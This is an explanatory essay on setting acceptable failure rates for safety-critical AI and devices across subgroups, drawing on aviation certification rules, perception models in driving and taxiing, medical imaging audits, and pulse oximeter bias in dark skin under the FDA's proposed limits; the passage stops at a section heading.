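# Setting acceptable subgroup failure rates for safety-critical AI

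## What an acceptance threshold is and how an average can hide a group's risk

Some machines can kill when they fail. A car's detection software may overlook a pedestrian, and a bedside monitor may show enough blood oxygen for a patient who has too little. No such system works every time, so a regulator or developer has to decide how much failure to accept before one goes on sale. The decision gets harder when the system fails more often for some groups than for others. Machine learning models in medicine often perform better for some kinds of patient than for others, according to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), and developers can miss the difference when they evaluate the models.

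A system's failure rate is the share of relevant cases in which it makes the dangerous error. For a device that looks for an illness, the relevant cases are the people who have the illness, so the failure rate is the false negative rate, or one minus the sensitivity. Dividing by all users instead would give a much lower figure. If one user in a hundred is ill and the device misses half of those who are ill, it misses an illness in 0.5% of its users, but its failure rate is 50%.

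An acceptance threshold is the performance that a developer must demonstrate before anyone may sell or use the system. Hospitals sometimes apply a similar threshold once the system is in use. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes "hard stop" thresholds, minimum performance levels fixed in advance, below which the hospital takes a device out of use at once. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out a process for estimating and controlling risk but, as *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* notes, does not define acceptable levels of it.

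A subgroup is a part of the affected population that shares a trait (such as age or skin pigmentation), a condition (such as low blood flow), or both. The worst-served group is the subgroup with the highest failure rate. Its errors are rarely due to chance alone. Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to fail under certain conditions. A persistently high failure rate in a subgroup suggests a failure mode.

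### Why a miss is usually the dangerous error

A detector can miss something that is there (a false negative) or report something that is not (a false positive, or false alarm). Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) point out in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* that missing low blood oxygen leaves a dangerous condition undetected, while a false alarm may lead staff to give oxygen that the patient does not need.

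On the road, a false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end collision only if another car is following very closely. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated that at 130 km/h a false alarm lasting a full second could cause severe injury only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. Misses depend less on other conditions to cause a crash. In the simulations reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), misses degraded safety more than any other perception error. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision, even though the detector had detected the vehicle again before the impact.

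False alarms still matter when setting an acceptance threshold, because developers can reduce misses by allowing more false alarms. Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the cutoff above which the score counts as a detection. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but produces more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. A device that sounded the alarm for everybody would have a failure rate of zero but be useless, so a limit on misses means little unless someone also monitors false alarms.

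### From an error to a death

The pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen, illustrates how many steps can lie between an error and a death. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% but the clip reads 95%. During the covid-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower, so this patient would stay at home instead of going to an emergency department. Hospital staff also use cut-offs, and *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, warns that they may discharge a patient because of a falsely high reading.

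Treatment then comes late or not at all. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined covid-19 patients in American hospitals whose arterial blood samples showed that they qualified for drug treatment. Patients whose oximeter readings were too high to show this received the drugs after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose readings agreed with the blood sample. The patients with the falsely high readings also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, though deaths did not differ significantly. The study probably understates the problem because it includes only patients who had the blood test that exposed the error. It leaves out anyone for whom staff skipped the test because the oximeter reading was reassuring.

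Low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, can starve tissue and impair the organs. The brain injury that follows severe cases is irreversible, as Skrifvars and Aneman (2025) note in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, looked for such harm in the records of 87,971 American hospital encounters. They called hypoxaemia "hidden" when a blood test showed a true oxygen saturation below 88% but the oximeter read 88% or more. About 24% of the patients with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital, against 15% of the others, and a day after the blood test their organs were working less well (7.2 against 6.3 on a standard score where higher is worse).

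This is only an association, and the comparison patients did not have hypoxaemia, so the difference in deaths combines the harm of low oxygen with the harm of overlooking it. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*. They found fairly consistently that patients with hidden hypoxaemia do worse than patients without it, but judged the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions on whether the consequences differ by race or ethnicity.

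Not every shortfall of oxygen does damage, either. The UK-ROX trial enrolled 16,500 ventilated patients and gave half of them a lower oxygen target. Their saturation ran about two points below that of patients in usual care, and 35.4% of them died within 90 days, compared with 34.9% in usual care, a difference that chance could explain. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* pooled nine such trials, with 20,447 patients, and found a risk ratio of 1.01. But staff in these trials chose the lower level on purpose and watched the patients constantly. In critically ill cancer patients, *Frequency of Hypoxemia and Hyperoxemia and Their Association With 90-Day Mortality* found that deaths rose with the severity of the hypoxaemia. The trial results may therefore not apply to a patient at home whose error is much larger than two points.

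Risk managers have a formula for this distance between error and harm. Under ISO 14971, as *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* explains, a false negative is a "hazardous situation" and not yet a harm. The probability of harm is

p₁ × p₂,

where p₁ is the probability of the error and p₂ the probability that harm follows once the error has occurred. If a device misses 2% of cases and 5% of misses lead to harm, one case in a thousand ends badly. Risk, in the definition that *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* takes from the international safety standards, also includes how severe the harm is. A failure rate is p₁ and nothing more.

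For cars, Oboril and colleagues likewise multiply the rate of missed objects by the probability that the car is in a traffic situation where a miss would cause a collision. Failing to see a vehicle that is pulling away, for example, harms nobody. Using drone recordings of German highways, they estimate that probability at 19.9% for misses serious enough to injure. To keep severe collisions to one in 100,000 hours, close to the human record on those roads, a detector could therefore make one such miss about every 20,000 hours. The figure covers only cars following other cars on highways and is based on the assumption that automated cars would get into dangerous situations as often as human drivers do.

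Video makes it less obvious what counts as one miss. A detector examines each frame separately, and *The missing link* (2021), a template for arguing that such detectors are safe, defines an error frame by frame. But the rest of the car's system also uses information from earlier frames. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software keeps tracking a stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and it takes five more misses to cause a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten at random, fourteen misses in a row would almost never happen, but real misses cluster. Oboril and colleagues ran an academic detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses, which together lasted 17 frames.

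The same authors give an example in which a per-frame rate conceals how long misses last. In 1,000 frames, a single miss that lasts 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames each both produce a failure rate of 50%. By the count of nine plus five, the long miss ends in a crash and the short ones do not. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) similarly found in simulations that how long an object stayed undetected had a much stronger effect on collisions than how often it was detected.

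A limit on failure rates is therefore not a limit on deaths. Two groups with the same failure rate may die at different rates if p₂ is higher in one of them, as it might be for pedestrians too slow to step out of the way. Regulators and developers still use failure rates, largely because they can measure them before anyone gets hurt.

### What an average leaves out

An overall failure rate weights each group's failure rate by its share of the cases. If a group makes up a share w of the cases and the overall rate is L, the group's own rate can be as high as L/w, which happens when all the failures occur in that group. For example, a group that makes up 5% of the cases could have a failure rate of 30% when the overall rate is 1.5%.

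Liu and colleagues report an audit that found a pattern close to this one in a program that looks for hip fractures on X-rays. The program was wrong in 2.5% of all cases and in 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints, such as patients with Paget's disease. By the arithmetic above, these patients made up at most 5% of the test set. The 50% is not strictly a failure rate because it includes false alarms, which were the auditors' main worry in patients with deformed hips, but the averaging works the same way.

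On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, a program for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on patients without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung. The program had learned to recognise the tube, and it did worst on the patients whose condition might not have been found yet. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem "hidden stratification" and measured performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats it as an open problem, partly because the records available to developers often do not show which patients belong to the subgroups that matter.

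### Three systems and four rules

An invented example shows how different thresholds apply when failure rates differ between groups. A safety system covers 100,000 people, each of whom presents one case that the system should detect. Group M has 95,000 people and group N has 5,000. Three new systems are candidates to replace an existing one.

| System | Misses in M | Misses in N | All misses | Overall failure rate | Gap between groups |
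|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 475 (0.5%) | 525 (10.5%) | 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 points |
| B | 2,375 (2.5%) | 150 (3%) | 2,525 | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| C | 5,700 (6%) | 300 (6%) | 6,000 | 6.0% | 0 points |
| Existing system | 2,850 (3%) | 600 (12%) | 3,450 | 3.5% | 9 points |

System A misses by far the fewest people, but more than half of those it misses are in N, which makes up a twentieth of the population. A member of N is 21 times as likely to be missed as a member of M. Choosing B over A would mean 375 fewer people missed in N but 1,900 more in M.

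An overall limit caps the failure rate averaged over everyone exposed. If the regulator sets it at 1.5%, only A passes. A per-group limit caps the failure rate within each subgroup. If that limit is 5%, only B passes, because A exceeds it in group N and C exceeds it in both groups.

Under a gap limit, the regulator caps the difference in performance between subgroups but doesn't set a required level of performance. With a cap of 3 points, B and C pass. C passes because its failure rate is the same in both groups, even though it misses more people than any other system in the table, including the existing one. The baseline rule requires that no subgroup fare worse than under the system being replaced. A and B meet this rule, but C does not, because the failure rate in M would double from 3% to 6%, even though the rate in N would fall by half.

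None of the three passes all four tests, though that depends partly on the numbers. If the overall limit were 3% instead of 1.5%, B would pass all four. The example also assumes that the failure rates are known exactly. A real test only gives estimates, which would be imprecise for a group as small as N.

Under a fifth answer, the evidence requirement, developers must test, report, design carefully and monitor, but no failure rate is set. For example, draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covered by Healthcare Dive, asks makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the demographics of the data behind them.

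## One limit on average risk: aviation certification

The first argument for an overall limit is that it gives every death equal weight, whichever group the person belonged to. In the invented example above, suppose that one miss in twenty is fatal in either group. System A's 1,000 misses then lead to 50 deaths and System B's 2,525 misses to about 126. An overall limit of 1.5% would prevent a regulator from choosing B over A, which would save about 19 people in the small group N but lose 95 in the large group M.

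People who did not know which group they would be in would also have reason to prefer it, because their chance of a miss is 1% under A and 2.5% under B. A developer can pass a gap limit by making one group worse off and helping nobody, but this always raises the average, so it cannot help the developer pass an overall limit.

Averaging also has a practical advantage because it pools all the data. A test of 2,000 people drawn in proportion from M and N would include only 100 from N. For System A, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points on the overall failure rate but about 6 points on the failure rate for N. With an overall limit, the regulator can use the more precise figure and does not have to decide which groups to consider or find out who belongs to them.

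The argument from total deaths assumes that a miss is equally likely to kill in every group. If it isn't, the regulator should average deaths instead of misses. A limit also only caps the total, so it minimises deaths only if the regulator sets it as low as the best available system can achieve.

### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion limit

Civil aviation has used limits on average risk since the 1960s, and it bases them on the harm a failure would do. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies them to airliners and other large airplanes through section 25.1309 of its regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes how manufacturers can comply. They first list the airplane's "failure conditions", the states that one or more failures can cause, such as an engine reversing its thrust in flight. They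 then assign each condition to a severity class, which determines how often the condition may occur.

| Severity class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
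| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | about 1 in 1 billion |

Conditions that do not affect safety have no probability limit. The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that all the hazards on an airplane added up to less than this proved onerous, so they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

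(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The calculation therefore starts from an estimate of how often accidents happened and assumes that an airplane has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. An airplane with 300, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total probability. The FAA has kept this limit because airplanes certified with it have had an acceptable safety record, but says that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Manufacturers usually calculate the probability of a failure from the failure rates of components, because nobody can fly a test airplane for a billion hours. A calculated probability below the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

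Aviation certification averages risk over flights, but unlike the overall limit in the invented example, its limit applies to each failure condition separately, so a manufacturer cannot make up for a poor rudder with an excellent fuel system.

### What the average covers and what it hides

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as

predicted occurrences over the operating life of all airplanes of the type ÷ total expected operating hours of those airplanes.

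If a manufacturer expects to sell 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet will fly 60 million hours. A condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would occur an average of 0.06 times in the life of the fleet. This fits the limit's wording, which requires a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur on any airplane of the type. In practice, manufacturers calculate the probability for a typical flight of average length and divide it by that length.

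Individual flights can be much more dangerous than the average, especially after a latent failure, one that nobody notices when it happens. Suppose that an airplane has a main control and a backup, and that losing both destroys it. The backup can fail without any warning, in which case mechanics discover the fault only at the next inspection. If the backup is dead on one flight in 1,000 and the main control fails once in a million hours, the average probability of catastrophe is

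1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The design meets the limit on average risk. But on the one flight in a thousand that departs with a failed backup, the probability of losing both controls is one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit. On the other 999, it is far below the limit because both controls would have to fail on the same flight. By the same arithmetic, an AI system's overall failure rate can meet a limit while the rate for a small group far exceeds it.

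The number of flights that depart with the airplane one failure away from catastrophe depends on how often mechanics inspect the part. In an example on MathPages, a website about mathematics, a fleet makes 70 such flights in its lifetime. If mechanics inspected the part only every 10,000 flights, the number would rise to 70,000, even though the part would fail no more often.

Before the FAA changed section 25.1309 in 2024, its regulations allowed it to approve an airplane design in which a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that made the change, attributes some past accidents, incidents and service problems partly to inadequate design standards for latent failures.

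### Extra limits for the riskiest flights

Aviation has never relied on average risk alone. Under an older rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. Manufacturers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight and design the airplane to survive it. Two components count as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they fail independently, for example because they share a power supply.

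The single-failure rule forces manufacturers to install backups, but it does little to protect a flight whose backup has already failed. The FAA (2006), in a notice setting up a working group on the problem, used "specific risk" to mean the risk to an airplane under certain conditions, such as after a latent failure, rather than its average risk. The group's interim report, attached to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2008), defined specific risk as the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition. It was concerned with flights on which the airplane is one failure away from catastrophe, and with flights whose risk exceeds the average limits for hazardous or catastrophic conditions.

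The group delivered its recommendations in May 2010. Its members agreed about ageing and worn parts, but the covering letter to the FAA lists seven dissenting opinions on latent failures. The European regulator adopted the recommendations in January 2020, and the American rule took effect on 26 September 2024.

Section 25.1309(b)(5) now covers every catastrophic condition that results from two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

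- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- after any single latent failure, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", which the FAA's circular puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less;
- for each active failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the latent failures that combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 caps the danger on an affected flight, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 roughly caps the share of flights affected. Manufacturers still have to meet the average limit, which can be the strictest of the three. A design exactly at both new limits would have an average probability of 1 in 100 million, ten times the average limit.

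The circular gives an example of a design that meets the average limit but not the new ones. A hidden part fails once in 250,000 hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it fails between checks is 4 in 1,000. The active part fails once in 10 million hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the probability of losing both is one in a billion, which is within the average limit. But the hidden part's 4 in 1,000 exceeds the new limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking it every 250 hours would bring that down to the limit. In another example, the hidden part almost always works, but the active part fails once in 50,000 hours. A flight on which the hidden part had already failed would then be twice as dangerous as the rule permits.

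Both numerical limits follow the 2010 recommendations. In 2022 the FAA proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to other important latent failures where practical. Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, objected that this could be burdensome. The FAA noted that the working group had recommended the limit only for combinations of two failures. For other latent failures, the agency made meeting the limit one acceptable way to show compliance.

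Another part of the circular stops manufacturers from averaging a risk over hours when the failure would not matter. If a failure matters only during landing, they divide its probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. For a failure with a probability of 5 in a billion per landing, dividing by a ten-hour flight would give 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit, but dividing by one hour gives 5 in a billion, which is too high even with the threefold tolerance.

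Weather gets similar treatment. When calculating the probability of a failure condition, manufacturers should usually assume that the airplane will encounter the conditions they designed it for, such as flying in cloud or landing in very low visibility. A system for landing in fog therefore has to meet the limit in fog, not on average across foggy and clear days. But the FAA still allows some averaging. For example, it lets manufacturers use a probability of 1 in 100 per flight for encountering crosswinds above 20 knots during takeoff and landing.

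### How far the comparison with groups of people holds

The groups in these rules are flights and conditions, and none of the limits refers to a passenger's age, skin pigmentation or any other demographic trait. The mathematics of averaging is the same for demographic groups, but the moral argument may differ.

The main difference is how long a person stays in the group. Passengers cannot tell which airplanes have a dead backup, and boarding one is largely a matter of chance. If one flight in 1,000 has a dead backup, a person who takes 1,000 flights will board about one of them. Over a lifetime, that person's risk comes close to the average, so an average over flights fairly describes the risk for most passengers. Under System A, members of group N face a 10.5% failure rate every time, so the overall rate of 1% understates the risk for all of them, however often they are exposed.

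The comparison is closer when the same people repeatedly face the same conditions. Someone who lives near a foggy airport, for example, will often land in fog. Aviation certification does not let the manufacturer average the risk of those landings with the risk on clear days, whether or not regulators had such passengers in mind.

The extra limits on latent failures are weaker evidence for protecting groups than they may seem. If latent failures affect passengers at random, capping the danger on the affected flights does little to spread risk more fairly. If the calculated average is correct and already acceptable, the cap can also be explained without fairness. A more plausible reason for the cap is that engineers do not fully trust the average. The FAA notes that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and two failures that a manufacturer believes are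 independent may have a common cause. A working backup gives an airplane some protection against such mistakes.

This reason does carry over to groups of people. A group may make up a different share of cases in use than it did in the test. If N made up 20% of cases instead of 5%, System A's overall failure rate would rise to 2.5%, above the limit of 1.5%, even though the system had not changed. So even a regulator who cares only about total deaths has reason to worry about a group with a very high failure rate.

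Aviation's ratios do not carry over to systems with much higher average failure rates. Aviation rules allow the risk on a flight after a latent failure to be about 10,000 times the average limit, but that risk is still only about 1 in 100,000 per hour. If a medical device has an average failure rate of 1%, a rate 100 times as high would mean missing every case.

### From a target for the aircraft to an error rate for a neural network

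Limits on failure probability have traditionally applied to an aircraft's hardware. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the standards for conventional software deliberately avoid such limits and instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would have more severe consequences. But a neural network can give wrong answers for some inputs even if its programmers followed the process perfectly. Proposed European guidance would therefore connect the performance of neural networks to the aircraft's safety targets.

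Pai shows how to do this for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted part of an airport. A camera on the airplane films the view ahead, and a neural network detects "No Entry" signs in the video. The pilots are also watching for the signs, so a failure to warn them counts as minor, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier analysis of how the system's parts could cause that failure set the sign detector's limit at 4 missed warnings in 10,000 flights. The average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each taxi operation is half that, or 2 in 10,000.

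The next step is to convert this target into an error rate for single images. The system examines 12 images as the airplane approaches a sign, and it confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of them. The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of each other, then

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12,

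where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives about 5 missed warnings in 100,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can thus be good enough for a target of 2 in 10,000, because the system combines 12 attempts.

Pai also estimates how many test images the developer would need. The permitted error in the measured rate is 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and the probability of a larger error should be at most 1 in 1,000. Meeting these conditions takes 26,393 independent images, according to a statistical bound that holds for any data distribution. Pai calls this figure pessimistic and notes that methods with stronger assumptions could reduce it.

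The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. They are likely to cluster, as they do in cars, because successive images show the same sign. In the extreme case, a network might miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and detect the others every time. It would meet the required miss rate of 0.1 per image, but the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target of 2 in 10,000. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the assumption only to set the requirements. The developer has to verify the finished system on realistic, correlated images, checking both that target and the rate per image.

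A less extreme example shows why the second check matters when some signs are harder to detect than others. Suppose 2% of signs are faded, and the network misses these in half of the images but misses other signs in only 5%. Its average miss rate per image is 5.9%, below the required 10%. However, the formula above implies that the system fails to confirm 39% of the faded signs. Overall it misses about 77 signs in 10,000, nearly 40 times the target, and almost all of them are faded. Even a developer who only had to meet an overall limit would therefore need to know how the network performs on faded signs.

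## A limit on the difference between groups: pulse oximeters

For years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged pulse oximeters mainly by their average error across everyone in a small test. In January 2025 it proposed also requiring that a device's average error differ only slightly between people with dark skin and people with light skin. Doctors, consumer advocates and device makers have disputed the proposal since.

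### How an oximeter turns light into a reading

A fingertip oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and near-infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much comes out the other side. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared than haemoglobin that does not. Skin, bone and veins absorb light as well, but by a nearly constant amount, whereas the arteries swell with every heartbeat and briefly absorb a little more. The device uses this pulse to pick out the arterial blood. For each colour it divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then it compares the two colours:

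R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared).

A higher R means less oxygen. To convert R into a saturation, the maker measures it in healthy volunteers while blood samples show their true saturation, and fits a curve to the results. A common textbook approximation is

saturation (%) = 110 − 25 × R,

which gives 95% when R is 0.6 and 90% when R is 0.8. An error of only 0.04 in R moves the reading by a full point.

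Many oximeters read higher in people with dark skin. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared, but in theory dividing by the steady part of the signal should cancel this out, because melanin does not pulse. One possible reason for the higher readings is that the red lamp emits a narrow band of colours instead of a single one. Melanin absorbs some of these colours more than others, so the light that reaches the blood does not quite match the light the maker calibrated for. But there is no agreed explanation. Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who test oximeters at the University of California, San Francisco, write in an article reprinted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* that nobody knows why pigment seems to affect only some models.

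### How an average error hides a group

The standard measure of an oximeter's error is the accuracy root mean square, or Arms. The tester takes a reading from the device (SpO₂) and a blood sample at the same moment (SaO₂, the true saturation), and repeats this many times in many people. With n such pairs,

Arms = √( Σ (SpO₂ − SaO₂)² ÷ n ).

Arms is in percentage points of saturation, although makers usually write it as a percentage. It combines bias, which is the average error, with spread, which is the standard deviation of the errors: Arms² = bias² + spread². Bias is positive if the device reads too high on average. If a device has no bias and an Arms of 3, about two thirds of its readings fall within three points of the truth.

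Under FDA guidance from 2013, a maker had to test at least ten healthy adults and obtain an Arms below 3%, or up to 3.5% for some sensor types. At least two participants, or 15% of them if that was more, had to have "darkly pigmented" skin, a term the FDA left to the maker's judgement. The maker did not have to show that the device worked well in those participants.

Suppose a maker tests 20 people, three of whom have dark skin. The device is off by five points in every reading from those three and by two points in every other reading. If everyone gives the same number of readings, then

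Arms = √(0.15 × 5² + 0.85 × 2²) = √7.15 = 2.67.

The device passes, although its Arms in people with dark skin is 5 points. Arms in that group could rise to 6.1 points before the device failed. If people with dark skin supplied 30% of the readings instead of 15%, overall Arms would be 3.2 points and the device would fail the same limit.

Squaring also removes the sign of an error, a problem that a larger share would not solve. A reading three points too high counts the same as one three points too low, but only the high reading can hide a shortage of oxygen. If a device reads one point low on average in light skin and one point high in dark skin, with a standard deviation of two points in both, its Arms is 2.2 in each group, so even calculating Arms separately for each group would not reveal the difference.

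Real devices come close to this. A meta-analysis, *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, pooled 3,270 pairs of measurements from 221 people with dark skin. The oximeters read 1.11 points too high on average, and 95% of errors were expected to fall between 1.9 points too low and 4.1 points too high. Yet Arms was 1.88%, well below the limit of 3%.

### What studies of patients have found

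Researchers have reported for nearly 40 years that oximeters give higher readings in dark skin, but this received little attention until the covid-19 pandemic. In 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan reported that oximeters missed low blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. Such a finding in intensive care led to further research and FDA action, according to the minutes of a meeting of the agency's outside advisers, *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024).

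Larger studies of hospital records have confirmed the pattern. NEJM Clinician summarises one from three American hospitals, with 128,000 pairs of measurements from 26,000 patients, in which Black patients were more likely to have hidden hypoxaemia. The review by Parr and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 207,464 patients. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment to the FDA on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that hidden hypoxaemia in the review was 67% more likely in Black patients than in white patients (95% confidence interval 47% to 90%). The absolute difference was a little over three percentage points, although the average reading differed by only about one point.

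Some of these errors affected treatment. In the covid-19 study by Fawzy and colleagues, falsely high readings were associated with delayed drug treatment. The oximeter read at least four points too high in nearly 20% of Black and Hispanic patients and 13% of white patients. Abrams also cites studies that link oximeter errors to racial differences in how soon patients received oxygen. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Parr and colleagues could not establish whether the consequences of hidden hypoxaemia differ by race.

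Hospital records have two weaknesses here. They list a patient's race, which is only a rough guide to skin pigmentation, and staff often took the blood sample some minutes before or after the oximeter reading. Another review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, rated 28 of its 44 studies as having a high risk of bias. Two newer studies avoided both weaknesses by measuring skin colour with an instrument and taking the blood sample and oximeter reading at the same time.

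Martin and colleagues tested five of the fingertip models that England's National Health Service gave to covid-19 patients at home, collecting 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. For the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in a patient with dark skin than in one with light skin. Although this difference was small, failure rates differed widely. When the true saturation was 92% or less, a reading above 94% was a failure because it was too high for the patient to seek help. Depending on the model, the failure rate at those saturations was 1.2% to 26.9% in light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% in dark skin. False alarms were less common in dark skin.

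The FDA-supported EquiOx study seems at first to contradict this. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment*, researchers took 1,760 pairs of measurements between 2022 and 2024 from 631 intensive care patients at a San Francisco hospital, of whom 14% had dark skin. The oximeters read too low in every skin-tone group, with a median error of −1.7 points. After statistical adjustment, readings in dark skin were about half a point higher than in light skin, which made them more accurate on average.

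Individual patients can get dangerously wrong readings even when the average error is low. A fifth of all the readings were too high, and the share was larger in patients with dark skin, as the study's first author, Carolyn Hendrickson, explained in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx*. Low blood flow, low body temperature and hypoxaemia itself also made a high reading more likely. Martin and colleagues found a similar pattern, with devices that read too low when the patient had plenty of oxygen and too high when the patient had little. Readings were shifted upward in dark skin, which reduced the error in patients with plenty of oxygen and increased it in patients with little. They conclude that the devices err in a different direction in dark skin, rather than simply working worse.

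In sleep apnoea, a sleeper's breathing repeatedly weakens or stops. Many sleep clinics count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports results from November 2026 on two large American cohorts. The researchers identified disturbances from airflow and then checked how many came with a 4% drop in oxygen. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity from the heart's response instead, they found no comparable difference, which suggests that the gap came from the oxygen measurement rather than the breathing.

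A constant bias could not cause such an undercount. If an oximeter always read two points too high, a fall from 95% to 90% would appear as a fall from 97% to 92%, which is still five points. The bias would have to grow as oxygen falls. This is plausible, because laboratory studies in the 44-study review found larger overestimates at lower saturations. However, the sleep study compared participants by race, and its evidence for the oximeter's role is indirect.

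### The FDA's proposed limits

*Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the FDA's draft of new guidance, proposes that makers test their devices on at least 150 healthy adults in a laboratory. They would lower each volunteer's oxygen in steps until the saturation reached about 70%, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of measurements. An assessor would match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. At least 25% of the volunteers would have to come from each of three groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10.

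The maker would also measure skin colour with an instrument and convert the reading into an "individual typology angle", which falls as skin gets darker. A device would then have to pass three tests.

| Test | True saturation 70–85% | True saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Arms over all volunteers | below 3% (whole range) | below 3% (whole range) |
| Largest difference in bias between any two skin-tone groups | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |
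| Difference in bias over 100 points of typology angle, measured where the sensor sits | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |

The first test is an overall limit and the other two are gap limits. The maker would have to show each result with 95% confidence, so a device whose true gap was just below 1.5 points would probably fail.

The choice of 3.5 and 1.5 points has little to do with what is safe for patients. When the FDA presented the figures to its advisers in February 2024, an official said they reflected the limits of current technology as well as clinical relevance. The FDA's Gene Pennello then acknowledged that the agency had chosen them based on what the test then planned, with 24 people, could show. The 2025 draft raised the number of volunteers to 150 but kept the same limits. A larger test can detect smaller gaps, so the size of the test no longer justifies the limits. Lipnick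 and colleagues add that the FDA derived them largely from preliminary data on one or two oximeters.

### What a permitted gap means near a cut-off

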